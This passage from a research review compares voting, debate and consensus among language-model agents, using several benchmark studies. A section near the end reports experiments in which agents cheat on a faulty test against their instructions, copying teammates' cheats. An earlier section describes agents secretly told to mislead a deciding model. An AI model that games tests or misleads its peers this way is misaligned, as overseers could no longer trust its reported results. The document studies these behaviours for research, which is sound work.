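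Choosing models from different families is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

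If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because models that are wrong this often will both be wrong fairly often by chance. Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families, using simple classifiers that read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activity. Joint acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Making each model more accurate would have reduced joint acceptance more than pairing across families did.

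Models' errors may overlap even more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of people. The true gap is probably smaller, because the human range comes from earlier research on different questions, and any group of forecasters, human or model, errs together when an event surprises everyone.

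This doesn't make debate the better default. If every agent holds the same false belief, no agent can correct it in a discussion. Discussion can help only when some agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and it can do harm whenever the vote is already right. In the Colombian test, voting got 84% of the questions right. On about 14%, it chose a wrong option although some model had the right one. A discussion would have to correct more of the 14% than it spoiled of the 84%. Some of the lone right answers were probably lucky guesses, because the test was multiple-choice. Chen shows how much the format matters. At least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly, but every model failed 10 of the 79 questions that required them to write their own answers.

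### Voting against debate on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested one group of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and another of five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, both small models from 2024. For each group, they compared a vote on the initial answers with debates of two, three or five rounds. The table gives the percentage of questions each procedure got right when every agent could see every other agent's answers.

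| Benchmark | Qwen: vote | Qwen: 2 rounds | Qwen: 5 rounds | Llama: vote | Llama: 2 rounds | Llama: 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 63.0 |
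| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Preferred replies (HH-RLHF) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| **Average** | **76.9** | **73.8** | **70.5** | **72.4** | **69.3** | **67.6** |

Two rounds of debate beat a single agent, which averaged 72% with Qwen and 62% with Llama. But the vote beat the debate by about three points with both models and needed only a third as many answers. Sparse debates averaged about the same as full ones, and centralised debates did worse.

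With Qwen, the vote's overall lead comes entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, the two-round debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote still leads on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%. Many of the differences on individual benchmarks are too small to interpret. For example, Qwen's debate leads on formal logic by only two questions out of 126. The preference benchmark, which involves predicting which of two replies people liked better, adds almost no evidence because every score is close to the 50% expected from guessing. That task depends more on judgment than any other in the set, so the experiment barely tests the prediction that voting is enough when no answer can be proved.

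The arithmetic row matters more because it seems to contradict the prediction that discussion beats voting when members can demonstrate the answer. The questions have the form $a + b \times c + d - e \div f$, with whole numbers up to 30, and any agent can check another's working. A single Qwen agent got 81% right. The vote raised this to 99%, as expected if the agents' wrong answers differ. Debate then lowered the group's accuracy to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

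The right answer had the most votes on 99 of the 100 sums, so persuasion by a wrong majority can't explain this. Agents that simply adopted the most common answer would have kept nearly all of the right answers. The agents got worse at arithmetic. Choi and colleagues publish the agents' average accuracy round by round, and the series seems to begin after the first exchange of answers. Its first value for Qwen is 54%, far below the 81% of an agent working alone. A small model may calculate less carefully when its prompt is full of other agents' solutions, or the instruction to revise an earlier opinion may have led it to change correct answers. Llama's agents lost much less accuracy. The row is therefore strong evidence that this debate procedure can ruin correct answers, but only weak evidence about whether agents can recognise a correct argument.

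The comparison between debate and voting also depends on how answers are scored. A scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it sometimes fails. Choi and colleagues greatly reduced these failures by asking agents to put the final answer in a fixed format. Scored this way, Qwen got 89% on school mathematics with debate and 94% with the vote. When they instead used the scoring method from the 2023 debate experiment by Du and colleagues, the result reversed, with 75% for debate and 67% for the vote. Part of debate's early success may therefore have come from better formatting. Even with the fixed format, a single agent running on the larger Qwen2.5-32B got 76% on the same benchmark, well below the 7B model's 87%, which suggests that some of the larger model's correct answers still went uncounted.

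The gap between voting and debate nearly closes with stronger models. On school mathematics, five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% by vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within about 1.5 points of each other on each of four benchmarks. Most of these scores are so high that a tie is weak evidence against debate, and the models are old by late 2026. Debate had a notable advantage only when the Qwen agents were given different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. It then scored 84.2% in medicine, against 82.4% for voting.

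### Why talking may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why voting works. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count each time it sees that answer.

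Suppose the agent sees five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three of them are right and two are wrong, so its expected counts become 6 and 4, and its expected belief is still 0.6. A particular round can go either way:

| Right answers among the five | Chance | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3 : 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 4 : 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 5 : 5 | 0.5 |
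| 3 | 35% | 6 : 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 7 : 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 8 : 2 | 0.8 |

Weighting each new belief by its chance gives exactly 0.6. The same holds for any starting counts. If they add up to $A$ and the agent's belief in the right answer is $p$, then after seeing $n$ answers its expected belief is

$$\frac{pA + pn}{A + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. The theorem requires that each agent's belief match the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. Identical agents that all see each other meet this condition.

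In this model, debate makes the group's vote slightly less accurate. Averaged over the rows of the table, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before one round of debate and 66.7% after it. The average agent is exactly as accurate as before, but the group has lost some of the independence that made its vote valuable. All five agents see the same five answers and move to the same new belief, so a misleading round misleads all of them.

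The theorem's weakness as an argument against debate is that its agents count answers and never weigh reasons. A complete proof and a bare assertion each add one to the count, so the update rule excludes demonstrability from the start. The theorem therefore describes how debate would go if agents responded only to how many others gave each answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether real agents behave this way.

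Choi and colleagues' data fit the theorem on some tasks. Through all five published rounds, the average accuracy of the Qwen agents stayed at 80% in medicine and 79% on sentence completion. But it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and from 77% to 73% on school mathematics. If the series begins after the first exchange, it also leaves out the largest change in arithmetic. These departures from the theorem don't favour debate, but they mean that the agents were doing something other than counting. Accuracy rose when Choi and colleagues changed the procedure to give right answers more influence.

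### Voting for reasoning, consensus for knowledge?

A popular piece of advice is to have agents vote on reasoning tasks and seek consensus on knowledge tasks. It comes from Kaesberg and colleagues, who compared four voting rules with three consensus rules. In the abstract they report that voting was 13.2 points better on reasoning and consensus 2.8 points better on knowledge. Both figures come from the 8B version of Llama 3. The appendix has results for the 70B version, and the two sets look quite different side by side. In this table a positive number favours voting:

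| Dataset | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | +13.1 | +13.5 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | +26.4 | −1.3 |
| **Average, reasoning** | **+13.2** | **+4.4** |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | −4.9 | −2.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| **Average, knowledge** | **−2.8** | **−0.7** |

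Two thirds of the headline figure comes from the murder mysteries. According to the appendix, the 8B model failed to follow the prompt on this dataset, both when it worked alone and under the consensus rules. A single agent scored 26% and the consensus groups 28%, while the voting groups scored 55%. The 70B model followed the prompt, and the advantage of voting disappeared. So the large gain seems to reflect whether a small model gave its answer in a usable form.

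Voting kept its advantage in reading comprehension when the model changed, but this seems to be mostly because consensus lowered scores rather than voting raising them. With the 70B model, one agent alone scored 69.5, the voting groups averaged 69.9 and the consensus groups 56.4. The dataset includes questions that the given passage doesn't answer, where the correct response is to say that the answer is unknown. In the 8B results, consensus did better than voting on those questions, and stricter consensus rules did better still. Voting's advantage came from the questions with an answer. Strict rules may make a group of models less likely to assert anything, much as they made Sorkin's groups miss signals. But under the consensus rules, unlike voting, the last agent wrote out the final answer. Since the scoring measures the overlap in words with a reference answer, wording alone could account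 for part of the gap.

The voting and consensus rules also differed in how long agents talked, so the experiment does not compare the decision rules alone. Agents under a voting rule discussed for three rounds before they could vote, and reached a decision after 3.4 rounds on average. Agents under a consensus rule took 1.4 rounds on average. On general knowledge questions, 80% of the groups that needed only a majority to agree finished after one round. Since agents spoke in turn, "consensus" often meant that one agent proposed an answer and the next ones approved it.

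Its more useful results concern independence. On the multi-step questions, groups of 8B agents improved by 3.3 points on average when every agent had to write a draft before reading the others'. They improved by 7.4 points when agents drafted separately and then saw only each other's solutions from the previous round, with no conversation. Groups with more varied answers tended to do better. Larger groups did slightly better, and longer discussion before the vote mostly made the result slightly worse. Kaesberg and colleagues also tried letting agents share their reasoning but not their final answers, which should help if agents are persuaded more by reasons than by how many others hold an answer. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the answers became more alike. The researchers attribute the drop to the restrictive prompt, so the result doesn't cleanly test whether these agents could recognise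 a good argument.

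## When does debate correct errors, and when does it spread them?

Debate improves on a vote only if agents with right answers persuade more of the others than agents with wrong answers do. According to the first of the four predictions, this should happen when agents can show that an answer is right, as in mathematics and logic. Debate's poor results on simple arithmetic count against this prediction, but the agents there seemed to calculate worse, which has little to do with persuasion. A better test tracks which agents changed their answers, in which direction, and whether an argument contributed to the change.

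### Arguments and pressure in human groups

The standard problem in this research is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Few people find this answer alone, but it is easy to follow once someone explains it.

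In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to individual students and to groups of students. Pecher (2026) reviews this research in *Social Reasoning in Machines* and reports that individuals fail such abstract problems about 90% of the time. Small groups succeed 70% to 80% of the time, provided at least one member has the right insight. However, if only 10% of people are right alone, just 41% of randomly formed groups of five contain someone who is. If such groups succeed much more often than that, they must sometimes find the answer by talking. In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier separated the effect of arguments from that of confidence and found that arguments explained more of the groups' success.

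Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory offers an explanation of why this works. They propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to judge other people's attempts to persuade. On this view, people are therefore lazy when they produce arguments and demanding when they evaluate them. One-sidedness hurts a person thinking alone, but in a group it divides the labour, since each member builds the case for one view and the others look for its flaws. As Pecher describes it, the process needs members who start from different views, defend them for long enough, criticise each other and give way to better arguments. Copies of one language model may well not start from different views or defend them for long enough.

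Two other well-known experiments seem to show the opposite. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several accomplices had given the same wrong answer aloud. Many participants repeated the wrong answer at least some of the time, even though the right one was easy to see. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had people estimate quantities repeatedly while seeing other people's estimates. The estimates converged, but the group did not become more accurate.

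People could not give each other reasons in either experiment. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Seeing other people's answers creates pressure to agree, while hearing their arguments can help a group reach the correct answer. For language models, the useful experiments separate the effect of answers from the effect of reasons.

### Large gains on logic puzzles

The best result for debate comes from puzzles much like Wason's. In Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, three agents have to work out who is a knight (always truthful), a knave (always lying) or a spy (either). Any agent can check a proposed solution by testing every statement against it. The agents first solve the whole puzzle alone, then discuss one character at a time, revising their answers as they go. The share of puzzles that the group solved completely rose steeply:

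| Characters in the puzzle | Group before debate | Group after debate | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% | 35% | 77% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% | 27% | 56% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% | 23% | 45% |

These gains are much larger than any in the comparisons between voting and debate, but the baseline is weak. Before debate, the group did worse than its average member, probably because weaker agents outvoted a strong one. The debate also made each agent go through the puzzle character by character, which for four characters means about ten responses per agent instead of one. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same step-by-step procedure, or take a vote among thirty answers. GPT-5 also broke ties, and it may have been stronger than the agents in the group.

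Agents of every model that started in a right majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 4%. The two stronger models therefore left wrong majorities far more often than right ones, as they should if correct answers have some advantage in debate. The weakest model stayed with the majority almost regardless of whether it was right. Some of the agents that corrected themselves might have found their mistake without any help, so even the 34% may overstate the effect of persuasion.

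### Changing answers without hearing an argument

Two experiments from 2026 include the missing control, in which agents answer again without seeing anyone else. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro to five copies of GPT-4o. On the 1,040 questions they analysed where the copies disagreed, every agent then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its original answer:

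| What the agent saw before answering again | Answers that changed | Average agent correct |
|---|---|---|
| (First answers) | | 36.9% |
| Nothing new | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| The other agents' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| The other agents' answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% |

Most of the nine-point gain in individual accuracy came from thinking again. Seeing the others' answers added 2.3 percentage points, and seeing their reasons added another 1.4. Without the control for thinking again, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of debate.

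The group's vote gained even less. Across all 4,900 questions, it was right on 76.2% at the start and on 77.35% after either solitary reconsideration or a full exchange of reasons, though the exchange used 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong. Individual agents can improve without improving the vote, for instance when a wrong agent joins a majority that was already right.

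Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found a similar pattern in a mixed group. Seven models from different companies, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether pieces of computer code were correct. After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy barely moved, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the judges that changed their verdict after seeing a clear majority, 96% moved towards it. Shu then repeated the round with some of the information removed and compared the results on 280 pieces of code:

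| What the judges saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First verdicts) | 43% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| Nothing new | 84% |
| The others' real verdicts, no reasons | 90% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

The reasons added about four percentage points to an increase of fifty-one. This doesn't prove that the judges ignored arguments, because each saw at most 400 characters of another's reasoning, and a longer explanation might have had a larger effect. The sample also leans towards easy cases. Shu dropped about half the original 600 pieces of code because at least one judge gave an unreadable verdict, and the dropped pieces were disproportionately ones the judges had disagreed on.

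Still, the loss of disagreement is itself a drawback, because dissent can show which answers need checking. At the start, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 pieces of code that Shu could follow throughout, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those 24. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and the judges all agreed on each of them. Checking every answer that drew dissent would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none after it.

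### How much of an advantage does the right answer have?

If arguments work as the theory predicts, a right answer should spread more easily than a wrong one with the same number of supporters. Hao and colleagues tested this on agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, adjusting statistically for how many others shared each agent's starting answer. When agents saw the others' reasons, 40% of the wrong agents with at least one right peer switched to the right answer, while 32% of the right agents switched to a wrong one, an eight-point advantage for the right answer.

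Surprisingly, the advantage was nine points when agents saw only the answers. Adding reasons made agents about seven points more likely to change in the right direction and eight points more likely to change in the wrong one. GPT-4o seems to have been better at recognising a right answer than at telling a good argument for it from a bad one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that arguments are what lead groups to the right answer, at least for this model on these questions. But MMLU-Pro mixes mathematics with subjects such as law and history, so the average could hide a larger effect in mathematics.

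Hao and colleagues also constructed sets of four peer answers, controlling how many were right. The last column below shows what would happen if the agent copied the most common peer answer and chose at random when two answers tied.

| Right peers, out of four | Agent ends up right | Copying the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 50% |
| 3 | 89.2% | 100% |

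A lone correct peer rarely prevailed, so "truth wins" doesn't describe these agents. The jump at two correct peers is consistent with "truth-supported wins", the scheme in which a correct member needs one supporter, but copying the most common answer predicts almost the same jump. The evidence that correctness has a separate effect is the modest excess over copying in the second and third rows, and part of that excess may come from agents that would have corrected themselves anyway.

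In the actual groups, 49% of the wrong agents that hadn't changed their answers when alone had no peer with the right answer, and for only 11% were most peers right.

How much harm the remaining wrong arguments do depends on the task and the model. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compared votes before and after two rounds of debate in ten teams of three, built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. Each team answered 100 questions per benchmark, in five repeated runs:

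| Benchmark | Teams that got worse | Average change | Range across teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 10 of 10 | −3.4 points | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 7 of 10 | −3.4 points | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4 of 10 | +0.3 points | −6.8 to +4.4 |

This order fits the theory, since a mathematical answer is easier to demonstrate than a common-sense one. But the effect of debate also depends on the models. Three copies of Llama lost three points on the mathematics benchmark, while three copies of GPT-4o-mini stayed at 94%. Being easy to demonstrate may protect a right answer only when the agents can follow the demonstration.

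*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* also reports that agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This is weaker evidence of harm than the fall in the group's score, because a group that starts out 75% correct has three times as many right answers as wrong ones to switch from.

So the first prediction holds only weakly for the models in these experiments. Right answers spread somewhat better than wrong ones with equal support. But no experiment here shows that debate clearly improves on letting agents reconsider alone, even on questions with provable answers. Knights-and-knaves puzzles remain the best candidate for an exception, and repeating that experiment with a control in which agents reconsider alone could settle whether they are one.

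### Why agents with right answers give way

Laughlin and Ellis's fourth condition for demonstrability is that correct members are able and motivated to show why they are right. This condition can be harder to meet when more members argue for a wrong answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent read the opinions of five others and then gave the final answer. The researchers secretly told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, largely resisted one or two such opponents, but their accuracy collapsed once there were three. With five opponents, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable.

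Following three out of five peers is sensible when their errors are independent. The errors here were not independent, because the peers were copies of one model and some were instructed to mislead. The deciding agent had no way to know this, so the results measure how easily an attacker could mislead it, not how often ordinary debates go wrong.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out mathematically when a correct minority can grow. Suppose a few agents have the right answer and nearly all the others share a wrong one. In each round, each minority agent has probability $c$ of stating the majority's answer instead of its own. An agent that does so comes to accept that answer with probability $a$, so the minority loses a share $ca$ of its members.

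With probability $1-c$ the agent speaks up, and two things can follow. Its dissent may prompt others to reconsider, at a rate $\rho$, and they reach the right answer with probability $r$. But the agent also sees that everyone disagrees with it. It may reconsider too, and then it ends up wrong with probability $1-r$. The net effect of speaking up is

$$\gamma = \rho r - \rho(1-r) = \rho(2r-1).$$

From one round to the next, the minority is multiplied by $1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$. It grows if this is greater than 1, which means that

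$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

For example, if $\rho = 1$, $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, then $\gamma = 0.6$ and $c^*$ is about 0.55. A correct minority that hides its view 30% of the time grows by 27% per round, while one that hides it 70% of the time shrinks by 17%. If $r$ is one half, reconsidering is no better than a coin toss, so $\gamma$ is zero and a correct minority can't grow even if it never hides its view. In the martingale theorem, debate has no tendency towards the truth because agents only count answers. Here the tendency comes from assuming that $r$ is above one half, which means that agents who reconsider are more likely than not to recognise a right answer.

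In tests on nine models in August and September 2026, Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion helped less as the rate of hidden dissent rose above a group's own threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. But forcing agents to speak up noticeably helped only GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning models already hid their views less often, but they were more likely to accept the majority's answer in private as well. Switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that split the facts among agents. On the main task, agents exchanged short recommendations and single clues instead of arguments, so the results are better evidence about conformity than about persuasion.

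Agents may also give way because they can't tell that an opposing argument is bad, which is a failure of the condition that members recognise a correct solution. Hao and colleagues showed three models a single peer that supported a wrong answer in increasingly elaborate ways. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer:

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
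|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 64 | 20 | 23 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 65 | 24 | 38 |
| Text that resembles reasoning but solves nothing | 78 | 12 | 36 |
| A plausible false argument about the question | 87 | 37 | 54 |

The researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the columns aren't a fair comparison between models. Within each column, a specific false argument worked best. Text with no real content swayed GPT-4o but made DeepSeek's newer model less likely to adopt the answer. DeepSeek's model may have learned to discount such text while remaining open to specific false arguments. The experiment didn't include sound arguments for right answers, so we can't tell whether those would have been more persuasive.

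Ko and colleagues found that more capable opponents misled the deciding agent more often. They call this "perceived expertise", although nobody told the agent which peers were experts, and the effect could come from better-written falsehoods. Longer arguments for a wrong answer also lowered accuracy more than short ones. In several tasks, Qwen agents lost more accuracy to a mid-sized Qwen opponent than to GPT-4o, perhaps because arguments in a model's own style persuade it more easily.

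A good argument can fail for the same reason. On the largest logic puzzles in Wu and colleagues' study, agents that received well-reasoned opinions from GPT-5 mini ended up right 80% of the time, compared with 93% when similarly rated opinions came from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Wu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't judge a strong model's reasoning. But GPT-5 mini's teammates may also have been weaker, since it couldn't be its own teammate.

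On common-sense questions, agents often lack the information needed to settle a dispute. Shu's judges had a similar but more avoidable problem, because they argued about whether code worked but couldn't run it.

### How far the remedies work

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested the simplest remedy, which is to tell agents to prioritize correctness. Its prompt promised a payoff for each correct answer, but it didn't reliably reduce the number of correct answers that agents abandoned, and in many cases the number rose. Warning agents against conformity is also of little use if they can't tell which of their peers is right. When Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told them to think independently, those agents made fewer harmful changes but also fewer helpful ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

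Mixing different models supplies the variety of views that the argumentative theory requires. Pecher reports that a suitably diverse set of models can significantly improve its answers through debate, even when each model is weak alone. Wu and colleagues found that variety helped modestly when strong models were present, but that little helped a team of only weak ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, a team of three different models gained 5.6 points from debate on general knowledge and reached 63%. But GPT-4o-mini, its best member, scored 83% alone, so debate recovered only part of the accuracy lost by mixing models.

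Another approach is to let the debate finish and then decide whether to overrule the majority. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds and were still split two to one on 686. The lone agent was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. Always siding with it would have been wrong about three quarters of the time, so the researchers trained a small statistical classifier to predict when to do so. The classifier uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents endorsed each other's reasoning, whether the lone agent held its position and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning.

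| Who decides when to overrule the majority | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and rules | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| The classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The true gain from the classifier is probably smaller, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark using the same data they scored it on. With a single cut-off for all benchmarks, also chosen on those data, the gain is 1.1 points.

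When a minority of agents was right, the classifier recovered its answer 69% of the time in school mathematics but only 6% of the time on common-sense questions. Apparently, it is easier to tell from a debate that a lone agent has found an arithmetic error than that it has better common sense. The mathematics sample is odd, however, because the three-model vote scored 71% on it, while *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93% on the same benchmark. The questions may have been unusually hard, or the program may have misread some answers.

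Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, try to identify the right minority with a scoring rule, in a method called AceMAD. Each agent states its own belief and privately predicts the average belief of the others. If $\hat q_i$ is agent $i$'s prediction and $\bar Q_{-i}$ is the others' actual average, its score and its new weight are

$$S_i = 1 - \lVert \hat q_i - \bar Q_{-i} \rVert^2, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{\eta S_i},$$

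where $\eta$ sets how strongly scores affect weights. The final answer weights each agent's belief by the square of $w_i$. The idea is that someone who sees through a common misconception also knows that others hold it, while those who hold it expect everyone to agree with them.

Suppose four agents are certain of answer D and one is certain of C. The lone agent expects the others to put 90% of their belief on D, so it scores 0.98. Each of the four expects all the others to agree on D, but a quarter of the others' belief is on C, so it scores 0.875. If these scores repeat every round and $\eta = 1$, the lone agent outweighs the other four after seven rounds.

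This calculation doesn't depend on whether C is true, so a lone agent that is wrong also gains weight if it correctly predicts that the others will disagree. The proof that AceMAD moves groups towards the truth assumes that the agent with the right answer predicts the group's answers more accurately than the other agents do.

The experiments can't show how often that assumption fails, because Liu and colleagues tested only questions that a single agent had consistently got wrong. Such questions leave few right answers to lose, so almost any procedure that makes agents change their answers will appear to help. The same selection helps explain why ordinary debate beat voting by eight points in their preliminary test. With GPT-4o-mini, AceMAD's six benchmark scores after three rounds average 43.3%, compared with 29.6% for the best ordinary debate. The paper's headline average of 49.9% doesn't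 match those scores. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, AceMAD averaged 62.7% after two rounds but 53.0% after five, about the same as one agent alone. Its score on medical questions fell from 70% to 27% between the second and third rounds.

A check from outside the group is more promising, if it comes early enough. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests for each piece of code. Before the debate, this corrected the group's verdict on two pieces of code and introduced no new errors. After one round of debate, it changed nothing, because a single vote can only reverse a four-to-three verdict, and almost none of those were left. The benefit was tiny in this sample, which contained few close votes even before the debate. But running the check early takes no extra work, so it is better to do it while the agents still disagree.

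### When a bad example spreads

Agents that work together also see what the others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study whether cheating spreads this way. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

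Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when they could see only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat themselves.

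In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the fault lies in the system that the members share. Every agent can see that the cheat passes the test and that correct code fails it, so the cheat is fully demonstrable. The process that lets a good proof win over a group can therefore spread a bad solution when the shared check is wrong. The labels also matter, because agents learn from them what the system permits. Vaid found that one sentence, saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat when working alone with no example to copy.

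Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record.

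Honest agents could slow the spread by speaking up. In the networks, posted warnings about the faulty test kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, after one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had marked it as accepted. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

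## Do groups of models follow the member who knows best?

Debate often fails because agents can't tell which of their peers is right. A group that knows which member is strongest only has to adopt that member's answer. The third prediction is that such a group will do as well as its best member.

### Human groups with and without a named expert

Human groups tend to perform about as well as their expert once somebody tells them who the expert is. Pappu and colleagues take this finding from Bonner, Baumann and Dalal's *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (2002) and from two papers that Philip Yetton and Preston Bottger published in 1982 and 1983. Pappu and colleagues ran no human groups, so they are comparing people and models across separate experiments.

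Groups that have to find the expert are less consistent. In the plane-crash exercise by Meslec and colleagues, student groups fell well short of their best members. Twelve of the groups were told to identify their most capable member and improve on that member's ranking, but they still scored 6.2 points below their best member. In a second experiment, 79 groups of about four students ranked 15 items for surviving on the moon, and on average they matched their best member almost exactly. Groups without guidance on how to decide scored 2.5 points below their best member. Groups that read how ants follow their most successful forager, and then devised their own rule from the story, scored 3.1 points above. The better the best member was, the further the group tended to fall short. Luck probably explains part of this, because a member with an unusually lucky ranking is hard to match.

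People also find it hard to treat each other as unequal. Bang and Frith describe an "equality bias", in which small groups give every opinion the same weight and members match each other's confidence, which hides differences in ability. Yet a group can follow its expert without noticing. *Group composition and performance*, by Bottger, reports studies with the same moon exercise in which members' actual influence depended mainly on their expertise, although their perceived influence depended mainly on how much they talked.

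Feedback on past performance helps groups of people recognise their expert. Social Science Space (2011) summarises an experiment by Golnaz Tajeddin and colleagues in which groups that received feedback gradually recognised their expert and gave that person more influence, although nobody could easily verify the right answer. Coll, Bain and colleagues, in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?*, also found that accurate feedback helped people spot expertise. But groups suffered when they received feedback and the researchers then gave the worst performer the power to decide.

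### Survival rankings with one informed agent

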